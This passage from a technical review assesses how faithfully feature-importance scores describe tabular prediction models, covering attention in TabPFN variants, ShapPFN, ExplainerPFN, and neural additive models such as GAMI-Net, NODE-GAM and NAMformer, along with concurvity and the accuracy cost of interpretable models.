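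Fifty well-chosen genes predict as well as the full set, which scored 0.953. Even 50 random genes come fairly close, which suggests that many genes carry overlapping information. This overlap makes the moderate stability of the attention rankings hard to interpret, because each fold has different context rows and the model may actually rely on different members of a group of similar genes each time. The ANOVA statistic, which tests each gene separately without a network, gives the most stable list but selects some of the least useful genes.

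The PAM50 result is a good check that the scores respond to the genes behind the labels. *TabOmics* treats it as a positive control rather than a biological discovery. It is weaker evidence that the model that ranked the genes relies on them, because the top genes were used in a different model, a logistic regression.

Kolberg and colleagues searched the medical literature for the ten highest-scoring genes in each of four cancers. For breast cancer, they found nine genes with a direct link to the disease and one with a link to cancer in general. For low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, they found only one direct link. They do not report how many links the same search would find for ten random genes. That number might not be small for a disease as heavily studied as breast cancer.

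### Changing the attention or the inputs

Biloš and colleagues intervened in TabPFNv2, a pretrained model. In the tenth of its 12 layers, an average of 93% of each prediction's between-row attention falls on a single context row. The model's accuracy depends on this pattern. When the researchers replaced the attention weights with equal ones, mean accuracy over 49 datasets fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the level reached by always guessing the most common class.

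However, the pattern determines which context rows a prediction uses, not which columns. The intervention did not change attention between columns, so it does not validate the scores of TabPFN-Wide or TabOmics. The equivalent test for columns would block the label token's attention to one column at a time and compare the effect on the output with the effect of shuffling that column.

The study does give a reason to doubt attention scores averaged over all layers. A simple classifier trained on TabPFNv2's internal vectors reached an accuracy of 0.47 after the ninth layer and 0.78 after the tenth. The attention score weights these layers equally, although their roles differ so much. The approach also does not work for every pretrained model. TabICLv2 compresses each row into a single vector before its main stack of layers, so columns do not have their own tokens there.

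*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* compares TabPFN's attention with SHAP values, which involve changing the inputs. Its simplest table has 1,500 context rows, two informative columns and six noise columns. In the third layer, most attention goes to the label token. It then spreads over the columns, and by the last layer it is concentrated on the two informative ones. SHAP also gives these two columns almost all the importance, and both methods rank the same one first. As the researchers added noise columns, up to a total of 512, the two informative columns stayed at the top of the attention ranking.

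When the researchers added correlated columns computed from the two informative ones, attention shifted from the originals to the new columns, while predictions stayed accurate. With eight such columns, one of the original two dropped out of the top two by SHAP value, in line with the attention rankings. A recovery test would count this drop as an error, but if SHAP shows that the output responds to the derived columns, the shift in attention was correct. This is the best evidence here that attention reflects which columns the model uses, although the paper shows the agreement only in plots, without measuring it. The comparison also covers only tables where TabPFN predicts well, so it does not contradict the failure at 30,000 columns.

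### ShapPFN: Shapley values with the prediction

Instead of reading scores from attention, a developer can train a pretrained model to output them. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, did this with ShapPFN, a small model based on TabPFN's design. It computes one contribution per column and adds them up to get the prediction:

f(x) = base + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … .

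Contributions that sum to the prediction are not necessarily meaningful. By the last layer, each column's token can contain information from the whole row. In the running example, the model could therefore predict perfectly by setting φ₂ to X1 + X3 and the other contributions to zero. The scores would then attribute the whole prediction to X2.

A penalty during training prevents this:

1. Compute the base and the contributions for the full row.
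2. Choose some columns to keep and estimate the average output as KernelSHAP does, by filling in the others from random rows.
3. Penalise the squared difference between this average and the base plus the contributions of the kept columns, with the same weights as KernelSHAP.

If the model keeps only X2 in the example, the average output is 0, so φ₂ must be 0. If it keeps only X1, the average is X1, so φ₁ must equal X1. For networks with interactions, no set of contributions matches every average, and the interventional Shapley values are the best compromise.

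Sena and Azevedo compared ShapPFN's contributions with KernelSHAP's on 50 rows from each of 14 datasets. The mean R² was 0.963, and the lowest on any dataset was 0.919. ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds on average, and KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. When they trained the same architecture without the penalty, R² fell to 0.179, which shows that an additive output alone is not enough to match KernelSHAP closely.

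The KernelSHAP values presumably come from running it on ShapPFN itself. If so, the comparison is a fairly direct test of faithfulness. The agreement covers only interventional Shapley values, which depend on unrealistic rows, and only narrow tables. ShapPFN was trained on tables with two to five columns, and the 14 datasets have about ten or fewer because KernelSHAP takes too long on wider ones.

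Producing explanations has little effect on ShapPFN's accuracy. Its mean AUROC on a standard set of classification tasks was 0.848, the same as for a matching model that does not produce feature contributions. Training took 12 times as long, but it only has to be done once. The full-sized TabPFNv2 reached 0.872, so a user who wants instant explanations currently has to accept a weaker model. ShapPFN also can explain only its own predictions.

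### TabPFN as a tool for explaining other models

A pretrained model can help explain any other model if its context holds that model's predictions instead of the labels. Olsen and Christensen use this to compute conditional Shapley values. For each subset of columns, they give TabPFN a context with only those columns and the explained model's predictions. TabPFN's output for a new row then estimates the expected prediction given those columns, with no further training.

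On an abalone table with eight columns, and therefore 256 subsets, TabPFN took about four minutes and was 3.3% more accurate than the best earlier method, which took almost 12 hours. On the 14 columns of the Adult data, TabPFN took three days, while a slightly more accurate tree-based method took 35 days. These times are not strictly comparable because TabPFN ran on a GPU and the other methods ran on a CPU. TabPFN was most accurate when the explained model was smooth, and did worse on random forests, whose predictions change in steps.

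Even when estimated accurately, conditional values give credit to X2 in the running example, so the method is more useful for studying the data than for auditing a network.

### ExplainerPFN and models nobody can query

All the methods so far require running the explained model or reading its internals. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) try to avoid both in *ExplainerPFN*. Their pretrained network takes a table of rows and a hidden model's predictions for them, and outputs an estimated Shapley value for each cell. An outsider with a record of a lender's past decisions could use it to explain those decisions without the lender's help.

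ExplainerPFN was trained on synthetic tables generated from random causal graphs. For each table, it learned to predict the SHAP values of a small neural network trained on that table, using only the rows and the network's predictions. A final step adjusts its estimates so that each row's values add up to the total required of Shapley values.

ExplainerPFN was tested on 11 real datasets, using the exact SHAP values of a random forest as the reference. The correlation between its scores and these values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. For comparison, other models were trained on a few of the forest's SHAP explanations. One of them, an ordinary TabPFN given explanations for ten rows, beat ExplainerPFN on seven of the 11 datasets. ExplainerPFN also got worse as the number of columns grew.

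Even a perfect version of ExplainerPFN could not always be faithful to the network. Suppose X2 were an exact copy of X1. A network that computes X1 + X3 and one that computes X2 + X3 would then make the same prediction for every row. In the row (1, 1, 1), the interventional Shapley values are 1, 0, 1 for the first network and 0, 1, 1 for the second, but ExplainerPFN receives identical data in both cases and must give the same scores. If it gives a score of 0.5 each to X1 and X2, it is wrong about both networks. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge this and aim for scores that are true to the data instead. In effect, ExplainerPFN estimates the average explanation over the training models that would have made similar predictions.

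That aim fits poorly with the test, which measures agreement with one particular forest. It may also be less ambitious than necessary. When X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, the recorded predictions distinguish the running example's two networks. A linear regression on the predictions of the network that computes X1 + X3 recovers weights of 1, 0 and 1 exactly, without querying the network. More generally, anyone with the recorded predictions can train a new model to imitate the hidden one and compute the new model's Shapley values. In their main experiments, Fonseca and Stoyanovich compare ExplainerPFN only with models trained on actual SHAP explanations, not with this simpler approach.

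If nobody can query a model, faithfulness can only mean that the scores are right about every model consistent with the recorded predictions. One could test ExplainerPFN by giving it the same table twice, once with the predictions of X1 + X3 and once with those of 0.9·X2 + X3. If the credit does not move from X1 to X2, the scores describe only the table. If it does, they carry some information about the hidden model, but only about its behavior on rows like the recorded ones.

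A regulator could reasonably use such scores to decide which columns to ask a lender about. But the scores could not show that the lender didn't use an applicant's sex if other columns in the records determine it, because a model that uses sex and a model that uses those columns instead could have made the same decisions.

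## Additive networks, whose scores are read from the prediction itself

An additive network gives each column its own small network and adds up the outputs to get the prediction. Each output is therefore that column's exact contribution, not an estimate. Gates, masks and attention weights can mislead because later layers can undo them, but an additive network has no later layer that mixes the columns.

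### One network per column

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, presented the standard version:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ),

where b is a constant and fⱼ is a network whose only input is column j. It might have three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons. All the networks train together. Afterwards, software subtracts from each fⱼ its average over the training rows and adjusts b to match. Otherwise one could move a constant from one column to another without changing any prediction.

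A plot of fⱼ against xⱼ shows everything the network does with column j. On intensive-care records, Agarwal and colleagues found that predicted risk dropped suddenly at 332 on a measure of blood oxygen. That value was the column's mean, which the people who prepared the data had filled in for patients without a measurement, most of whom were healthier. The plot was faithful to the network, and the drop came from how missing values had been filled in.

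The spread of a column's contributions gives a global score. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, use the variance,

D(j) = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢⱼ)²,

and divide it by the total over all terms to get an importance ratio. In the running example, f = X1 + X3 has variances of 1, 0 and 1, so the ratios are 50%, 0% and 50%.

This score agrees with permutation importance because shuffling column j changes the output only through fⱼ. The mean squared change is twice D(j), apart from sampling error. Shuffling can create unrealistic rows, but they don't distort the result because fⱼ takes only column j as input. For a single row, the centred contributions equal the interventional Shapley values.

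In classification, the contributions add up to the log-odds, not the probability. A contribution of 1 raises a 50% probability to 73%, but a 95% probability only to 98%.

### Pairs of columns

A sum of single-column terms cannot represent interactions, so some additive networks include terms for pairs of columns. GAMI-Net uses a small network for each pair. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) uses trainable decision trees, each restricted to one column or one pair. The scores still account for the whole prediction, but the same function can now be written as different sets of terms, which give different scores.

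Take the switch, which outputs A when S is 0 and B when S is 1. Two pair terms, (1 − S)·A and S·B, can do all the work and leave the single-column terms at zero. If the three columns are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the same function is also

0.5 + 0.5a + 0.5b − s·a + s·b,

where a, b and s are the columns minus their means. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) gives an algorithm that reaches this second form. It repeatedly takes the average of a pair term at each value of one column and moves that average into the column's own term, which leaves the output unchanged. NODE-GAM uses this method. GAMI-Net instead penalises overlap between pair terms and single-column terms during training, so it separates them only approximately.

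After purification, A, B, the pair A–S and the pair B–S each have 25% of the importance, and S alone has none. A reader who checks only the single-column scores would conclude that S doesn't matter. Splitting each pair's share equally between its two columns gives A and B 37.5% each and S 25%. Shapley values also split a purified pair term equally when the columns are independent.

GAMI-Net drops weak terms entirely, so their scores are exactly zero, as with closed gates. In a simulation with 100 columns and 10,000 rows, it kept exactly the six columns and two pairs that mattered. An explainable boosting machine, which has the same additive form but uses decision trees, kept all 100 columns and gave the true terms only about 80% of the importance.

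However, GAMI-Net considers a pair of columns only if it has kept at least one of them on its own. It would therefore normally miss the pair of fair coins in the earlier example, where neither coin has an effect alone. Yang and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from this rule in their tests.

An exact score can also be hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pair terms of NODE-GAM and similar models are too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike restricts each pair term to a simple asymmetric bell shape. On six datasets, this model was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms.

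### A transformer with single-column terms

Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, add single-column terms to a transformer. Their model, NAMformer, computes

f(x) = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G(x),

where G is a transformer that receives every column. Each fⱼ is a one-layer network that takes the column's embedding before the transformer mixes it with the others. The scores come from the fⱼ and leave out G, which can add to a column's effect or cancel it. In the running example, all of the following versions compute X1 + X3.

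| Single-column terms | Transformer term | Variances for X1, X2, X3 |
|---|---|---|
| X1, 0, X3 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | X1 + X3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| X1, 0.9·X2, X3 | −0.9·X2 | 1, 0.81, 1 |

To make the single-column terms identifiable, Thielmann and colleagues randomly drop terms during training, so that each must be useful without the others. They prove a bound on the distance between b + fⱼ and the average label given column j alone. That average reflects the column's association with the label, whether or not the network relies on the column. For X2, the average is 0.9·X2, so a NAMformer whose b + f₂ matched it exactly would give X2 a high score even if its output ignored X2.

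To get a useful bound, Thielmann and colleagues also make a strong assumption, that the error is spread evenly over the patterns of dropped terms. They need it because the proof uses the cases in which every term but one drops out, and these are rare in training. If each term drops out independently 10% of the time, a model with eight columns trains on a given column alone about once in 110 million draws.

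NAMformer's results on simulated data are more encouraging. The label was a sum of single-column effects plus the product of all the columns. With nine effects, NAMformer's curves matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on how it encoded the columns, compared with 0.51 for a neural additive model. But the columns were independent, so the simulations could not reveal the problem with X2. An auditor should also shuffle each column and rerun the whole model, and report the variance of G beside the scores.

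### Weighted inputs in a linear layer

Amekoe, Dilmi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Reinforcement Attention Mechanism For Tabular Learning*, multiply each column by an attention weight and pass the results to a linear layer:

f(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ · aⱼ(x) · xⱼ.

Two networks read the whole row and produce a query and a key for each column, and the weight aⱼ is the average product of the query and key entries for column j. The column's score is βⱼaⱼxⱼ, which includes the weight βⱼ of the layer that follows, whereas a gate value omits it. The scores add up to the output, but each column's score leaves out any influence the column has through the weights on other columns.

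In one test by Amekoe and colleagues, the label is 5x₁ − 5x₂ when x₅ is at most 0 and 5x₃ − 5x₄ otherwise. A perfect model of this form gives x₅ a score of zero in every row. Yet they point out that without x₅ the model would do no better than a linear regression, which has an R² of 0.50 here, compared with 0.997 for the full model. They report that the scores found the two relevant columns 99.8% of the time, compared with 75.5% for Shapley values computed for XGBoost. That test ranked only x₁ to x₄, so missing x₅ did not lower the result.

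The model can also divide credit for the same prediction in more than one way. If A and B lie between 0 and 1, it can compute A·B by weighting A by B, which gives A all the credit, or by weighting B by A, which gives B all the credit.

*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) describes a related design that gives each column several curves and mixes them using weights computed from the whole row. The contributions again add up exactly but omit a column's influence on the mixing of other columns' curves. A training penalty on differences between a column's curves can reduce this influence. If each column's curves are identical, the mixing has no effect and the model is an ordinary additive network.

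Exact weights can also apply to learned features instead of columns. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) builds a network whose last step is linear in 64 learned features, and describes each feature by a rule such as "age at most 20.5 and at most 24.5 working hours a week". The weights are exact, but the rules are approximate, and this one covers only 43% of the training rows that strongly activate its feature. An average prediction on the Adult data involves about 30 active features, and none of their weights is a score for age or hours alone.

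### Near-equal networks with different faithful scores

Even a score that covers the whole prediction describes only one trained network, and another may predict almost as well. Compare f = X1 + X3 with

g = 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 + X3.

They differ by half of X1 − X2, so the expected squared error of g is only 0.05 higher. If the noise has variance 1, g would have the lower error on about one in seven test sets of 100 rows.

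| Network | Variance of contributions (X1, X2, X3) | Importance ratios | Squared change in output after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1, 0, 1 | 50%, 0%, 50% | 2, 0, 2 |
| g | 0.25, 0.25, 1 | 17%, 17%, 67% | 0.5, 0.5, 2 |

Each set of scores is faithful to its own network, so an auditor would be right to report that f does not use X2 and that g relies on it as much as on X1. Together, X1 and X2 matter almost as much in g as in f. Their summed contribution has a variance of 0.95 in g and 1 in f, so a single score for the pair would be nearly the same in both networks. The ratios make the pair look less important in g only because X1 and X2 are scored separately even though they move together.

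Statisticians use the term concurvity for this problem, in which a sum of other columns' curves can closely reproduce one column's curve. The choice between f and g may then depend on training settings. Agarwal and colleagues penalize squared contributions, which add up to 2 for f and 1.5 for g, so their penalty favors g. A penalty on the number of columns would favor f. They also drop whole columns at random during training to spread credit over correlated columns.

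Chance in training can also affect the curves. Agarwal and colleagues train up to 100 networks and plot all their curves together to show where the networks disagree. An average of additive networks is itself additive, so the average curve describes the combined model exactly, but the average score does not. For example, the average of f and g gives X2 a variance of 0.06, while the average of their scores for X2 is 0.125.

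Chang and colleagues found a real case in hourly bike rentals. They plotted single-column curves from four models with errors between 99.8 and 100.7 rentals. The curves for hour of the day were similar in all four. In three models, the curves showed rentals rising as the temperature fell below about 11°C, and falling in summer. The curves from the fourth model, which included pairs of columns, showed neither pattern. Temperature and month are closely related, so a model could probably attribute some of the effect of one to the other. Chang and colleagues find the fourth set of curves more plausible, but each curve is exact for its own model.

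Concurvity also affects attempts to remove bias. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on criminal records and found that it predicted higher risk for Black defendants. They suggest keeping race during training and then deleting its curve, because a model trained without race may shift the effect to correlated columns. If X2 were the protected column, deleting its curve would change g to 0.5·X1 + X3 but leave f unchanged, although X1 carries much of the same information as X2.

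### The cost in accuracy

Additive models that include pairs of columns now compete with most other methods. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested one built from smooth curves called splines on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. It ranked 11th of 29 methods in regression and 7th of 32 in classification. Models with only single-column terms did less well in the paper's trials. Because the model includes every pair, a table with 100 columns produces 4,950 pairs, too many for anyone to inspect.

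Another test used data from regions that had been removed from training. Across 22 datasets, the additive model's R² fell by 0.25 less on average than that of LightGBM, a tree ensemble. Two datasets account for more than 60% of this advantage, and the median advantage was 0.12. This is promising for additive models, but the comparison excluded datasets on which both models failed or both did very well.

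Ranks do not measure how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing an additive network. Older results, published by Chang and colleagues in 2021, show how much this loss of accuracy varies between tables. They compare additive models with NODE, the unrestricted network on which those models are based.

| Data and measure | Single columns | With pairs | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, error | 100.7 | 49.8 | 36.2 |
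| Higgs, misclassified (%) | 29.7 | 25.7 | 21.0 |
| Customer churn, AUC (%) | 84.9 | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| Intensive-care deaths, AUC (%) | 83.2 | 84.6 | 84.3 |

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Networks tended to do better on larger tables and those with more columns, though their advantage shrank over time. The literature search ended in November 2024, so this review too mostly covers older models.

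In experiments by Thielmann and colleagues, the neural additive model's squared error on house prices was 0.451, compared with 0.111 for FT-Transformer. NAMformer reduced the error to 0.148, helped by a transformer term that its scores leave out. On credit applications, the neural additive model did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.777.

### Whether high-stakes uses should prefer them

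Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead of explanations of black boxes. Agarwal and colleagues cite her to support their claim that explanations added after training often fail to match what the model computes. The credit and intensive-care results support using interpretable models, because they lose little accuracy there and give the bank or hospital exact scores.

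An additive network with only single-column terms can't represent interactions between columns. In the bike data, rentals peak around 9 am and 5 pm on working days, and from 10 am to 3 pm on other days. The network has only one curve for the hour, with two commuter peaks, so it predicts a rush hour on Sundays too. Its scores describe that prediction exactly, even though the prediction is wrong. A hospital using such a network could similarly miss the danger of two drugs that are harmful only in combination.

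A bank or hospital can largely decide whether an additive network is suitable by training three networks on its own data, one that adds up scores for single columns, one that also includes pairs of columns, and one with no such restriction. If the single-column network is as accurate as the others, within the variation between random seeds, there is little reason to use a model that needs a separate explanation. If it is much less accurate, adding pairs may be enough to close the gap. On the bike data, pairs recovered 79% of the accuracy lost by using single columns.
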